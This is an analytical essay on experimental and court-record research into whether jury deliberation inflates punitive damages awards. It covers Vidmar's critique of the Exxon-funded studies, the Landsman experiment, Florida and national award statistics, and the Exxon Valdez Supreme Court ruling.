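Discussion could reduce the influence of a lawyer's requested award if a juror reminded the others that the figure isn't evidence. But all the jurors have heard the same figure, so a juror whose own amount has risen because of it will find that the others' amounts are high too. No juror can show what the jury would have thought without the request. Discussion alone therefore seems unlikely to remove much of the effect, though only an experiment with deliberating juries could establish that.

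Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was after learning that it happened. It matters for punitive damages because jurors decide whether a company recklessly ignored a risk after learning that someone got hurt. The review by Kerr and colleagues includes one study, by Dagmar Stahlberg and others, that compared individuals with groups, and the groups were slightly less biased. A small improvement in one study is weak evidence that discussion corrects the bias, especially since jurors who all know about the accident share the bias from the start.

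### The judge's instructions

Reid Hastie, David Schkade and John Payne ran an experiment in which juries deliberated, to test whether jurors follow the law on punitive damages. They recruited 121 six-person mock juries in the Denver area, showed them videotaped summaries of four real cases, and gave them full instructions on when the law allows punitive damages. The jurors had to distinguish recklessness from ordinary negligence. In all four cases, a court had ruled that punitive damages were not justified.

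Feigenson reports that 58 percent of the mock juries voted to award punitive damages. Among the juries that reached a verdict, the figure was 67 percent. Juries made these awards partly because they did not work through all the conditions the law requires.

The researchers offer two standards for judging the juries. One is the final ruling in each real case, which is open to dispute because the trial judges in two of the four cases had firmly believed that punitive damages were appropriate. The other is the list of legal conditions in the instructions. A jury that skips a condition has made a mistake even if its verdict is right, and the researchers said they were more interested in these mistakes than in the verdicts.

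Juries that paid more attention to the instructions were less likely to award punitive damages, which suggests that discussing the instructions helped. But this is a correlation, and causation could run the other way, because jurors who already doubted that the company was reckless had more reason to bring up the legal definition of recklessness. Researchers could test the link by requiring some juries to discuss each condition for punitive damages in turn and letting others deliberate as they liked.

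The 58 percent figure also doesn't show whether discussion made mistakes more or less common. That requires comparing the verdicts with the jurors' private votes. If most jurors on a typical jury had privately favored an award, majority rule alone would have made awards more frequent.

### Companies that weigh costs against safety

Under the economic theory of negligence, a company should take a precaution only if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. The economist Kip Viscusi tested whether jurors agree. Participants read about an airline that had declined to spend $2,000 repairing a cargo door. In each version, the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss was $1,500, so the airline was right by the economic standard not to make the repair.

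| Chance of an accident | Loss if it happened |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $15,000 in property |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1.5 million in property |
| 1 in 100,000 | $150 million, with 29 deaths |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $1.5 billion, with 290 deaths |

Overall, 84 percent of the participants voted for punitive damages. The share was 74 to 78 percent when the accident destroyed only property and 95 to 96 percent when people died. In another of the book's studies, jurors were more likely to punish a company if they knew it had done a competent cost-benefit analysis before acting. Participants in both studies answered alone, so the results don't show what a jury would decide after discussing the case.

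The social decision schemes show how much that could matter. If every juror has an 84 percent chance of voting for punitive damages, the result for six-person juries would be as follows:

| How the jury decides | Juries that award punitive damages |
|---|---|
| It adopts the view of one juror picked at random | 84% |
| The majority wins, and ties go either way equally often | 97% |
| One juror who opposes the award convinces everyone | 35% |

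The same private opinions could therefore lead nearly all juries to punish the airline, or only about a third of them. The result in the last row holds only if the other jurors accept the economic argument once they hear it. That is doubtful, because many people object to the reasoning itself and would not see it as a solution they had missed.

Feigenson argues that jurors may be entitled to object. They may believe that a company should take any practicable precaution against a foreseeable accident unless the cost is far out of proportion to the risk. By that standard, a company should spend $2,000 to prevent an expected loss of $1,500. About 30 percent of the roughly 90 judges who read the same stories also voted for punitive damages, and 69 percent did in the version with 290 deaths.

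If a juror makes a mistake multiplying the probability by the loss, another juror can correct it. But a juror who correctly calculates an expected loss of $1,500 and still thinks the airline should have fixed the door disagrees with the economic theory about what companies owe their passengers. Viscusi's 84 percent may include both kinds of juror, and their votes alone don't show which is which.

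### What talking can improve

On tasks with a clear right answer, groups do better than individuals on average, though usually not as well as their best member. Groups have more memory to draw on, and one person's remark can remind another of something from the trial. This may be why the larger juries in Horowitz and Bordens's experiment remembered more of the evidence.

Group discussion also seems to reduce the tendency to explain what someone did by their character rather than their circumstances. In one experiment that Kerr and colleagues cite, people were told how others had behaved in the same situation, and only those in groups took that information into account. This could help a jury that has to decide whether an employee skipped a safety check out of callousness or because everyone at the plant did. However, groups tend to discuss what all their members already know, so even though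 jurors attend the same trial, a detail that only one of them noticed may never come up.

The Arizona Jury Project, which filmed 50 civil trials and their deliberations, gives the best view of how real jurors handle evidence. Arizona's courts had introduced several jury reforms and wanted to know how they affected jurors. One was a 1994 rule that lets civil jurors discuss the evidence among themselves before deliberations begin. Diamond, Vidmar and colleagues (2003) evaluated this rule in *Inside the Jury Room*. Arizona's Supreme Court allowed the filming on the understanding that only the researchers would see the tapes. According to the American Bar Foundation's *Researching Law* (2007), 95 percent of the jurors agreed to take part.

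Diamond and Salerno report that many of these jurors began deliberating with only tentative views of the facts and a rough idea of the law. They often turned to the judge's instructions early. They pooled their impressions of the witnesses' incomplete and conflicting stories to work out the most plausible account, and they noticed inconsistencies within and between witnesses' testimony.

In the ABA Journal's *A Peek into the Jury Room*, Diamond calls it a misconception that jurors make up their minds before deliberating, vote immediately and let the majority browbeat everyone else. This is compatible with the finding that majorities usually win, since a majority can win because it has more people to offer reasons. But it suggests that mock juries may understate the effect of discussion. Committing to a private figure before deliberating may have made some of the Phoenix mock jurors less open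 to persuasion than the tentative jurors in Arizona.

The recordings are good evidence that jurors check each other's memory and reasoning. They can't show how often this leads to a better verdict, because nobody has an independent record of the right verdict. The jurors also knew about the cameras, which may have made them more careful.

The rule for reaching a verdict could affect how much of this checking happens. *Revisiting the Unanimity Requirement* (Diamond, Rose and Murphy, 2005) used real deliberations to question the trend toward non-unanimous civil verdicts. When a verdict doesn't have to be unanimous, the other jurors can outvote one who has spotted a mistake. Under a unanimity rule they have to answer that juror, though the rule also protects a juror who is stubborn and wrong.

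## How sound are the experiments, and have others repeated them?

The most detailed criticism of these experiments is Vidmar's 2004 article on the book *Punitive Damages*. The book urged policymakers to give "serious consideration" to replacing jury awards with a schedule of civil fines, and Vidmar argued that its data could not support such a change. He had already taken a side in the dispute when he and the law professor Theodore Eisenberg drafted a brief to the U.S. Supreme Court in *State Farm v. Campbell*. The brief, signed by 21 social scientists and legal scholars, opposed the researchers' policy claims.

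Vidmar judges the experiments by three standards. An experiment has internal validity if only the factor under study could have produced the result, external validity if the result also appears with other people and cases, and ecological validity if its conditions resemble those in which people really make the decision. He finds faults throughout the book, but they differ from one experiment to another.

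| Experiment | Who decided | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage and dollar awards (Austin) | Individuals | Cases of six to ten sentences, with no arguments from lawyers |
| Deliberation (Phoenix) | Juries of six | A case of 13 sentences that mostly favored the plaintiff; another jury had already set the compensation |
| Plaintiffs' requests | Individuals | No argument from the defense and no figure of its own |
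| Whether to award punitive damages (Denver) | Juries of six | Appeal courts had ruled out punitive damages in all four cases |
| Probability of detection | Individuals | Very short cases, and a deterrence formula that left out retribution |

Only the Phoenix and Denver participants discussed the cases, and the Denver juries decided whether to award punitive damages, not how much. The book's evidence for the severity shift therefore comes from Phoenix.

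### One-sided evidence

The researchers printed one of the Phoenix cases, *Glover*, in which a child swallowed allergy medicine. Vidmar counted eleven sentences in it for the plaintiff and two for the defense. Jurors read that the company's safety caps often failed, that the company had played down the risk in an internal memo, and that the Food and Drug Administration had warned the company. The defense replied that the caps were generally effective and that the warning had only been verbal.

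The ratio of eleven to two somewhat overstates the imbalance. Four of the eleven sentences covered the accident and the compensation, much of which jurors would need to know in any version of the case. Each side's closing argument was two sentences long. But five sentences gave evidence of the company's misconduct, and none gave evidence in its favor.

Vidmar thinks this imbalance could explain the shift. If nearly all the facts favor the plaintiff, most of the arguments in the jury room will too, and research on group polarization predicts that the jurors will move further toward the plaintiff. He would expect no shift, or more shifts toward lower awards, if the evidence were balanced.

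One-sided evidence can produce a severity shift only if it changes what happens during the discussion. Making the company look bad isn't enough, because that would also raise the jurors' private amounts, and the researchers compared each verdict with the median of those amounts. Suppose the jurors' median in *Glover* would be $300,000 with balanced evidence and $1 million with one-sided evidence. A jury that settled on its median would award more in the second version, but neither version would show a shift.

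A severity shift could arise if different jurors noticed different damaging facts and then pooled them. Vidmar cites an experiment by Martin Kaplan and Charles Miller in which mock juries in a criminal case heard facts that either incriminated the defendant or favored him. Discussion moved jurors toward guilt when the facts were incriminating and away from it when they were favorable. Juries whose members had heard the facts in different orders remembered and shared more of them. The balance of the evidence can clearly affect which way a group moves.

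The Phoenix cases were only thirteen sentences long, so there were few facts that some jurors would miss and others could point out. If pooling facts caused the severity shift, such short cases should have made it smaller, and a long, one-sided trial might produce a larger one. But jurors can also think of reasons that aren't in the materials, so the short cases don't entirely rule out this explanation.

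The milder Phoenix cases are a better test, since punishment ratings tended to fall after discussion and the arguments therefore cannot all have favored harsh punishment. By Vidmar's reasoning, the dollar awards should have fallen too, but most of the smaller non-zero awards were above the jury's median. One-sided evidence may well explain why ratings rose in severe cases, but it doesn't explain the higher awards in these milder ones.

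The objection is stronger as a limit on how widely the result applies. The researchers did not test the same case with a weak and a strong defense, so nobody knows whether a strong defense would reduce the shift. On the other hand, *Glover* may not be typical of the 15 cases, since the median jury awarded nothing in three of them. Some imbalance is also realistic, because a real jury has usually found the defendant's behavior outrageous before it sets an amount.

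### The missing defense figure

Vidmar's complaint about the missing defense figure applies mainly to the experiments on plaintiffs' requests, in which participants heard how much the plaintiffs wanted but nothing from the defense. He remarks that in a real trial, the company would have had good grounds to sue its lawyers for malpractice.

Other experiments on compensation suggest that the omission matters. Saks and colleagues gave some mock jurors both a low and a high figure. Their awards were about as large as those of jurors given no figures, but varied less. Mollie Marti and Roselle Wissler varied the amounts both sides suggested for pain and suffering. Higher requests from the plaintiff raised awards and made them more variable, although an extreme request lowered awards. A figure from the defense lowered awards and made them less variable, but a very low figure raised them.

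A damages figure from the defense might have lowered the Phoenix verdicts without removing the severity shift. Jurors would have heard it before writing down their private amounts, so the median of those amounts would probably have fallen along with the verdict. If the median in *Glover* had dropped from $1 million to $500,000 and jury awards from $4 million to $2 million, verdicts would still have been four times the median.

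But the figure could also have affected the discussion. A juror who wanted to award $200,000 could have said that the company's lawyer had proposed a similar amount. If awards rise because jurors on the low side have little to say, giving them a number to cite might narrow the gap. Their lack of arguments is a more promising explanation of the shift than one-sided evidence, because it applies to dollars and not to ratings.

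Vidmar cites a review of damages research in which Edie Greene and Brian Bornstein describe an experiment with deliberating jurors. A defense figure apparently reduced awards, at least when an expert proposed it. But the verdicts could have been lower simply because jurors favored lower amounts before deliberating. To test the figure's effect on the severity shift, researchers would have to compare each jury's verdict with the amounts its members favored beforehand, with and without the figure.

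### Short cases, a short discussion and hung juries

The Phoenix jurors had a page of text and learned that another jury had already awarded compensation. Real jurors may spend days or weeks hearing witnesses and seeing documents, and they usually decide on liability and compensation themselves, so they know a great deal about the defendant by the time they consider punishment. Vidmar also objects that the Phoenix jurors had to give both a rating and a dollar award, which could have influenced each other. This is less of a concern because half the juries set the dollar award first, and the order made no significant difference.

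The effect of the 30-minute limit is harder to judge. A longer discussion might have produced a larger shift if jurors raise their figures as they hear more arguments. But if some agreed to a high amount just to finish in time, the limit made the shift larger. With more time, a juror might also have asked whether a $10 million punishment made sense next to $200,000 in compensation. Researchers could test this by giving some juries half an hour and others as long as they wanted.

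Leaving out the hung juries could not have reversed the direction of the shift, but it may have affected the spread of the awards. Members of those juries presumably disagreed more than most at the start. If those juries had reached verdicts, some very high and others very low, awards would have been even less predictable than the published figures suggest.

Feigenson notes that the book reports no significance test for the severity shift, although he thinks it looks significant. A rough calculation supports him. If each of the 330 juries that awarded money had been equally likely to end above or below its median, about 165 would have ended above it, with a standard deviation of 9. About 274 did, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

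He also regrets that the researchers did not report what the Phoenix jurors said, which makes it hard to test whether one side had an advantage in argument. He criticizes the book for omitting the possibility, which the researchers had conceded in 1999, that good new arguments caused the shift.

The experiments also covered a narrow range of cases. Feigenson points out that those in the book involved personal injuries and environmental damage, while most real punitive awards come from business disputes and intentional wrongs. The Phoenix cases were all personal injuries, so the experiment doesn't show whether discussion would raise awards in a fraud case like *Gore*. Fraud might make jurors just as angry, but those arguing for a higher award couldn't point to an injured child.

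### Problems with the other experiments

Vidmar considers the Denver experiment fatally flawed. It was based on four real cases in which appeal courts had ruled that the trial judge should not have let a jury consider punitive damages. He argues that this is a legal question for judges, and that a jury's job is to decide facts. In the one case summary he could examine, he counted 30 sentences favoring the plaintiff and three favoring the company.

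He and Feigenson also object that all four rulings rejected punitive damages, so a mock jury could differ from the courts only by being too willing to punish. Adding cases in which courts approved punitive damages could have shown whether juries also failed to punish when they should have.

Vidmar is less convincing about the Denver juries that could not agree. He counts them as decisions against punitive damages because the plaintiff has the burden of proof. Counting them this way lowers the share of juries favoring an award from 67 percent to 58 percent. But in court, a hung jury normally leads to a new trial, not a victory for the defendant.

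The choice of cases weakens the claim that juries punish too readily, but it matters less for the finding that many juries skipped conditions in the judge's instructions.

Richard Lempert, a legal scholar, found a more basic mistake in an experiment on hindsight by Reid Hastie and Kip Viscusi. He obtained the questionnaires and raw data and found that people in one condition were told to answer as ordinary citizens, while those in another were told to imagine themselves as jurors. According to Vidmar, Lempert's reanalysis showed that the assigned role substantially affected the answers. A gap between the two conditions could therefore have come from the role rather than from hindsight. The severity shift doesn't have this problem, because it is measured by comparing each jury's verdict with what the same six people had written beforehand.

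Feigenson questions the researchers' basis for calling awards erratic. They considered the .42 correlation between two statistical juries in Austin very low. He compares it with the .41 correlation between law school admission test scores and first-year law grades. People do often rely on predictors no better than this, but it is reasonable to expect closer agreement between the two statistical juries because they judged identical cases, whereas an admission test and a year of coursework measure different things.

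### From mock juries to policy

Even if every experiment were sound, the results would not settle whether juries should set punitive damages. Catherine Sharkey, a law professor who reviewed the book, called the proposal to remove juries premature. According to Vidmar, she thought the book neglected both the role of appeal courts in controlling extreme awards and the possibility that punitive damages compensate society for wider harm. If judges correct extreme verdicts, the system may work tolerably well even if verdicts vary a lot.

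MacCoun raised a difficulty with calling verdicts wrong. As Feigenson recounts, he asked why courts wouldn't simply use an external test of the correct verdict to decide the case, if such a test existed. Recommending that juries be replaced because their awards are bad depends on having such a test, but the severity shift does not, since the researchers measured it against jurors' own prior views.

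MacCoun also argued that mock juries are best used to explain patterns in verdicts, and court records are better for estimating how large those patterns are. On this view, the Phoenix experiment may help explain why discussion raises awards, but the fivefold increase in the most severe cases is not a forecast for real trials.

The book acknowledges some of these limits, including that a simulation cannot "replicate the sense of gravity and importance of a courtroom decision". It defends the experiments on the grounds that most cases were based on real ones, the instructions came from actual trials, all the participants were eligible for jury service, and the results were repeated across experiments. But repeating a result with similarly short cases doesn't show that it would hold in a full trial.

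The researchers were not consistent about policy. Near the end of the book, Sunstein wrote that the findings "do not point directly to social reforms", but then suggested that an ideal system might use specialists instead of juries or judges. Viscusi had called for abolishing punitive damages for corporate safety and environmental harms. In reply to a draft of Vidmar's article, he said that he meant only matters already covered by federal regulation and had never advocated abolishing punitive damages in general.

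Hastie and Viscusi also disagreed with their critics about what punitive damages are for. In their reply to Lempert, they defended their description of jurors as risk managers. They said that they could not spell out a clear rationale for the jury's moral role or a way to evaluate the moral quality of its judgments. That difficulty is real, but it doesn't justify judging jurors by deterrence alone when punishment is also a legal purpose of the awards.

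### Exxon's funding

Exxon paid for much of this research while it was appealing the punitive verdict over the Exxon Valdez oil spill. In May 1999, the *National Law Journal* reported that the company was citing the studies in its appeal of a $5.3 billion award. According to Vidmar, the American Tort Reform Association, a group that campaigns to limit such lawsuits, used the research in a brief supporting Exxon. A group of large corporations also cited the research to the U.S. Supreme Court in *State Farm v. Campbell*.

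The findings also influenced judges in cases that did not involve Exxon. In a 2002 tobacco case, federal judge Jack Weinstein called the book "pathbreaking". He relied on it to predict that damages would vary widely and that local juries would award more than a jury in a national class action.

The researchers disclosed the funding in their papers, and the book acknowledged partial sponsorship by ExxonMobil. Feigenson declined to judge the work by who had paid for it, and disclosed that Sunstein had written a jacket endorsement for one of Feigenson's own books. Vidmar left two questions for others to investigate: how Exxon chose which studies to fund, and why most of them appeared in student-edited law reviews instead of peer-reviewed journals.

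A sponsor can influence a body of research without changing any data, by paying for studies of questions whose answers are likely to help it. The Phoenix researchers, for example, tested cases in which injured people sued companies, but not cases in which companies sued each other. Yet some of their results were of little use to Exxon, including the finding that discussion did not make juries more willing to award punitive damages in the first place. Experiments by people with no connection to Exxon are a better check on the funding's influence than disclosure, which can't show how large that influence was.

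### Independent experiments on group awards

Some of the independent evidence predates the Phoenix experiment. Researchers have cited Diamond and Casper's 1992 mock-jury study as evidence that the median of the amounts jurors chose privately predicts the verdict well. Feigenson cites the same study as finding something similar to the severity shift, because its juries awarded more than the average individual did.

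These two uses of the study are compatible, because a good predictor can be consistently too low. Suppose the medians in three juries are $100,000, $200,000 and $400,000, and the verdicts are $150,000, $300,000 and $600,000. Adding 50 percent to each median gives the verdict exactly. Using medians to represent juries, as the researchers did in Austin, can therefore show which awards will be higher while underestimating all of them.

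The higher group awards that Hulbert and colleagues found in 1999 point the same way, though they may depend on who was suing whom.

The main contrary evidence comes from a 1998 experiment by Stephan Landsman, Shari Diamond, Michael Saks and others, which was much more realistic than the Phoenix study. The researchers adapted a script from an actual trial and hired actors to play the lawyers and judge in a courtroom. People eligible for jury service went through a form of jury selection, watched a two-and-a-half-hour video and deliberated to a verdict. In the case, the defendants had knowingly concealed that their product, which contained beryllium, could be fatal.

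In an email that Vidmar quotes, Saks said it was "not apparent" that discussion had amplified the awards. He added that in trials that dealt with all the issues together, juries could be expected to award less than individual jurors who had not deliberated.

This is a serious challenge to the severity shift, but Saks made a different comparison from the Phoenix researchers. An expected award is the sum of each possible amount multiplied by its probability. If half of individual jurors would award $2 million and the rest nothing, the expected award is $1 million. If a quarter of juries award $3 million and the rest nothing, it is $750,000. Juries would then have the lower expected award even though they gave more whenever they gave anything. A few very large amounts chosen privately by individuals could also raise their average far above their median, so a jury could award less than the average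 and still exceed the median of its own members.

Saks said the award amounts also showed no apparent amplification, so his conclusion doesn't rest only on the chance of an award. But he said this in an email, and Vidmar gives no dollar figures from the experiment.

Vidmar suggests that this experiment supports his view that balanced evidence would remove the shift. It doesn't test that idea directly, because the researchers varied the strength of the case for compensation but kept the evidence about whether the defendants deserved punishment the same in every version. That evidence was highly damaging, since the defendants had hidden a fatal danger. If damaging facts were enough to make discussion raise awards, discussion should have raised them here. The longer trial or the fuller defense may explain why it didn't, but the experiment did not separate those possibilities.

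Diamond and colleagues also reported that, in the Landsman project, the standard deviation of juries' damages awards was much smaller than that of jurors' private amounts before deliberation. In Phoenix, by contrast, the range of dollar awards was wider for juries than for individuals in several cases. But pooling several people's views narrows the spread even without discussion, so the Landsman result doesn't show that discussion improved on taking the median of jurors' private amounts.

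Vidmar points out that the book never mentions the Landsman experiment. The book's authors claimed to know of "not a single instance" in which their results disagreed with other experiments or with statistical studies of real verdicts. That claim was too strong, even if differences in method turn out to explain why Landsman's results conflict with theirs.

None of these independent experiments closely repeats the Phoenix study. Each used different cases, presented them differently or compared groups with individuals in a different way. But the Landsman project collected jurors' private amounts before they deliberated. If the records still exist, researchers could calculate the median for each jury and count how many verdicts exceeded it. That would directly test the severity shift in a far more realistic trial, without recruiting new jurors.

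## Do real punitive awards show the same pattern?

Court records don't include the amounts jurors privately favored before deliberating, so they can't show whether discussion raised an award. They also can't show what a second jury would have awarded in the same case. They can show how large real awards are, how much they vary and how well the facts of a case predict them. Vidmar complained that the book *Punitive Damages* paid little attention to these records, which in his view contradict its picture of erratic juries.

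### The size of typical awards

Vidmar and Mary Rose examined 270 punitive awards by Florida juries from about 1988 to 2000. The median ratio of punitive to compensatory damages was 0.7 to 1, so in a typical case the punitive award was smaller than the compensatory one. The table gives figures for some of the main types of case, in 1999 dollars.

| Type of case | Cases | Median punitive award | Median ratio to compensation |
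|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle accidents | 63 | $21,579 | 0.1 |
| Fraud, contract and other financial harm | 47 | $318,055 | 1.0 |
| Assaults | 43 | $59,832 | 0.4 |
| Products liability | 20 | $666,936 | 0.8 |
| Professional negligence | 12 | $1,006,172 | 2.5 |
| All types | 270 | $151,871 | 0.7 |

Mock juries in Phoenix punished much more heavily than juries in Florida's product cases. In *Glover*, the allergy-medicine case, the median jury awarded $4 million on top of $200,000 in compensation, a ratio of 20 to 1. Discussion explains only part of the difference, because the median individual had privately chosen $1 million before discussion, already five times the compensation. The one-sided evidence may also have contributed, and so may knowing that nobody would have to pay.

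National figures also show that punitive awards are uncommon and usually moderate. According to the U.S. Bureau of Justice Statistics, plaintiffs received punitive damages in 700 of the 14,359 trials they won in 2005, or 5 percent. The median award was $64,000, and 13 percent of the awards were $1 million or more. In 76 percent of the trials with both punitive and compensatory damages, the punitive award was no more than three times the compensatory award.

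The records also support Feigenson's criticism that the experiments neglected business disputes. *Punitive Damage Awards in Financial Injury Jury Verdicts* (Moller, Pace and Carroll, 1997) reports that almost half of all punitive awards came from disputes over financial harm. Juries awarded punitive damages in about one in seven verdicts in these disputes, compared with fewer than 4 percent of civil verdicts overall.

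### Predicting the punitive award from the compensation

Awards can have a low median and still be unpredictable. The main evidence that they are predictable comes from *The Predictability of Punitive Damages* (Eisenberg and colleagues, 1997). Eisenberg and colleagues analyzed a year of jury trials in 45 of the most populous U.S. counties and found a strong correlation between compensatory and punitive damages. They found the same relationship in 25 years of awards from California and from Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago.

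The analysis used logarithms, because awards differ by multiples. In simplified form, the model is

log(punitive award) = a + b × log(compensatory award) + e

where a and b are constants estimated from the data and e is the part of the award that the compensation does not predict. Studies of this kind found that the compensatory award explained 46 to 47 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the punitive award. That is a lot for a single variable, but the remaining errors are still about 73 percent as large as they would be if the compensation were unknown (the square root of the unexplained share).

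The results in dollars show why both sides can cite the 1997 data. If the compensatory award is $500,000, about 5 percent of punitive awards would be $10,000 or less and another 5 percent would be $6.5 million or more. The midpoint on the logarithmic scale, about $255,000, is a useful estimate for someone studying thousands of cases, but a company facing one trial also has to plan for an award 25 times that large.

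Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues raise this objection in *Is Incoherence Outrageous?* (2002), noting that defendants pay in dollars, not "log dollars". They say a range of $10,000 to $1 million looks much smaller when expressed as 7 to 9 in log units. The correct base-10 logarithms are 4 and 6, but the gap of two units is right. Readers who remember that each unit means a tenfold difference can still see the uncertainty on a log scale.

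A second problem is that the jury usually sets the compensation too. If a generous jury chooses high figures for both kinds of damages, the two will be correlated even if another jury would have chosen low figures for both. The company also doesn't know the compensatory award before the trial. Jonathan Karpoff and John Lott could explain only 1 to 2 percent of the variation in punitive awards without knowing whether there would be one. Vidmar dismisses that result because they used only two crude variables, the type of lawsuit and the defendant company, and had no measure of how badly the defendant behaved.

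The economist Mitchell Polinsky went further, arguing in *Are Punitive Damages Really Insignificant, Predictable, and Rational?* (1997) that the 1997 results were consistent with random awards. Suppose every jury spins a wheel to set punitive damages at a tenth of the compensation, the same amount, or ten times as much. Punitive awards would still be much higher on average in cases with more compensation, so the two would be correlated. But a defendant who owed $500,000 in compensation could pay $50,000 or $5 million in punitive damages, depending only on the spin.

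The 1997 data allow a rough comparison with the Phoenix experiment. If the logarithms of real punitive awards follow a bell curve, then in cases with $500,000 in compensation, the largest award in the middle 80 percent would be about 155 times the smallest. In Phoenix, the largest verdict in the middle 80 percent was about 51 times the smallest for the same case. Real awards should vary more, because defendants who owe the same compensation may have behaved very differently.

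By this arithmetic, if real juries were as erratic as the mock juries in Phoenix, differences between juries would account for about 60 percent of the variance that the compensatory award leaves unexplained. Differences between the cases, including the defendants' conduct, could account for the other 40 percent. The correlation that Eisenberg and colleagues found is therefore compatible with real juries being as unpredictable as the mock ones, but it doesn't show that they are.

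### Judges and juries

A judge who sets damages alone doesn't deliberate with anyone. If discussion raises awards, juries might be expected to punish more heavily than judges. Hannaford-Agor, Eisenberg and colleagues (2006), in *Juries, Judges, and Punitive Damages*, compared the two using thousands of trials from 1992, 1996 and 2001. They found that juries and judges awarded punitive damages in about the same ratio to compensation. The U.S. Supreme Court later quoted these figures from the study:

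| Ratio of punitive to compensatory damages | Juries | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Mean | 2.90 | 1.60 |
| Standard deviation | 13.81 | 4.54 |

The medians show no sign of a severity shift, but one could still have occurred. Judges might favor higher awards than the typical juror does before discussion, in which case a shift would bring juries up to the judges' level. Discussion could also raise both compensatory and punitive awards. If jurors privately favor $100,000 of each and the jury awards $200,000 of each, the punitive award has doubled, but the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages is the same.

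Juries' ratios varied much more than judges', as they would if discussion made awards less predictable. But the judges and juries heard different cases. Lawyers who expect a very large award may prefer a jury, which would give juries more extreme cases. An earlier comparison by Eisenberg and others took account of differences in the types of cases. According to Vidmar, it found no substantial difference in how often judges and juries awarded punitive damages or in the basic ratio. Juries' awards ranged more widely for a given amount of compensation, but the researchers thought only a trivial number exceeded what a judge might have awarded.

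Joni Hersch and Kip Viscusi disagreed, arguing in 2004 that juries are more likely than judges to award punitive damages and that they award larger amounts. Controlling for the type of case cannot settle the dispute, because two fraud cases may differ greatly in how much evidence of malice the lawyers have.

### Reconciling the experiments with the verdicts

Eisenberg, Rachlinski and Wells (2002), in *Reconciling experimental incoherence with real-world coherence in punitive damages*, considered how experiments could find incoherent judgments while verdicts seemed fairly orderly. They accepted the experiments on comparing different kinds of harm and agreed that people have trouble turning moral judgments into numbers. But they argued that if this made legal decisions as incoherent as the experiments implied, people would be unable to plan their lives and the legal system would be close to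 collapse.

They answered that legal institutions make up for some of the weaknesses of individual judgment, much as medicine and engineering do. Appeals and settlements reduce many high awards. The public may not notice, because news reports focus on the most outrageous verdicts and leave out the sensible ones.

They also tested whether category-bound thinking, comparing a case only with others of its kind, affects real awards. A jury hears one case, while a judge sees injuries, frauds and many other wrongs over a career. If judges compare across categories, their punitive awards for bodily injury should be larger relative to compensation than those of juries, just as participants in the experiments awarded more for an injury after considering a financial loss.

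The records fit this prediction. Juries' punitive awards had about the same ratio to compensation whether or not the case involved bodily injury, while judges' ratios were much higher in the injury cases. Eisenberg, Rachlinski and Wells saw this as modest support for the experimental findings.

Sunstein and colleagues replied that the support was stronger than that, because the test was so unfavorable to their theory. It used compensation to stand for both the harm and the outrageousness of the conduct, though compensation measures only the harm. They also doubted that judges compare different kinds of cases unless someone prompts them to. But the result supports their theory only if judges do make such comparisons. If they don't, judges must have punished injuries more heavily for some other reason, such as differences between the injury cases that went to judges and those that went to juries.

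Their more persuasive reply was that awards can be predictable without being coherent. Jurors have no modulus to set how much punishment a dollar represents, so they may use the compensatory award as a reference point. Suppose every jury awards punitive damages equal to the compensation. A fraud that cost a bank $10 million would lead to a $10 million punishment, and an injury that cost a child $500,000 would lead to a $500,000 punishment. Anyone who knew the compensation could predict both punitive awards exactly, yet most people who saw the cases side by side might want a harsher punishment for whoever injured the child.

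This would also explain part of the difference between the experiments and the court records. Compensation was the same in all 15 Phoenix cases, so jurors could not use it to distinguish the cases. In real trials it may range from $1 to many millions, so even a loose tendency to award more punitive damages when compensation is higher would produce a strong correlation between the two.

Sunstein and colleagues were also unsurprised by the lack of public alarm. People rarely compare punishments for different kinds of wrongs, and few would be outraged to learn that the amounts were inconsistent. The researchers suggested that a presidential candidate who gave a speech on the subject would attract little attention. A legal system can therefore seem to work well even if its penalties make little sense together.

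### Selection and reduction

Juries set punitive damages in only a small and unusual group of disputes. Most civil cases end without a trial, and when both sides agree on what a jury would do, they have good reason to settle. The cases that reach a verdict may therefore be harder to predict than those that settle. But settlements could also make recorded awards look more predictable than juries are, because a company that fears an enormous award may pay to avoid the trial.

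Eisenberg and Heise found that plaintiffs who sought punitive damages and won their case at trial received them about 30 percent of the time. The rate was about 60 percent when compensation was $1 million or more, and over 60 percent for intentional wrongs such as assault. Juries seem to respond to the seriousness of the harm and the conduct. Eisenberg and Heise's statistical models correctly classified about 70 percent or more of the outcomes, but always predicting no award would also have been right about 70 percent of the time.

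Judges then reduce many of the largest awards. A jury awarded $2.7 million in punitive damages to a McDonald's customer scalded by hot coffee. The court reduced this award, and the parties settled for less than $600,000 (Robbennolt, 2002, *Determining Punitive Damages*). In a study of products liability cases with punitive damages, Viscusi found that plaintiffs received only 29 percent of the original punitive award.

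Some of the largest verdicts have unusual explanations. Vidmar reports that six of the 20 largest awards in the Florida data were against defendants who had no lawyer, and a seventh was against a company already in bankruptcy. At least half of the 20 led to a reduced payment or no payment.

Sunstein and colleagues write that courts reduce or overturn over half of punitive awards, and treat this as evidence that juries perform badly. The source they cite supports the figure only for product liability cases. Eisenberg, Rachlinski and Wells treat reductions as evidence that the system works. Both can be right, since a judge may correct a jury's bad decision, but these corrections mostly lower awards. Cutting a $4 million award brings it closer to other awards, but does nothing for a plaintiff like Yates, whose jury awarded no punitive damages for much the same conduct.

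Robbennolt concludes from the research that the popular image of runaway juries is wrong, though jurors have trouble expressing their outrage as a dollar amount. She points out that court records describe real decisions, but the patterns in them could have other explanations.

### Exxon Shipping v. Baker

The U.S. Supreme Court considered these records in the case over the Exxon Valdez, which struck a reef in March 1989 and spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. The captain, Joseph Hazelwood, had been drinking and left the bridge two minutes before a necessary turn, although he was the only person aboard licensed to navigate those waters. The jury also heard disputed testimony that Exxon managers knew he had started drinking again after treatment.

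The jury found Hazelwood and Exxon reckless and awarded punitive damages of $5,000 against him and $5 billion against the company. The judge had told the jurors to consider the defendants' finances, which may help explain why the company's punishment was a million times the captain's. An appeals court eventually cut the $5 billion to $2.5 billion. In 2008, the U.S. Supreme Court limited it to $507.5 million, equal to the total compensation and about a tenth of the jury's award.

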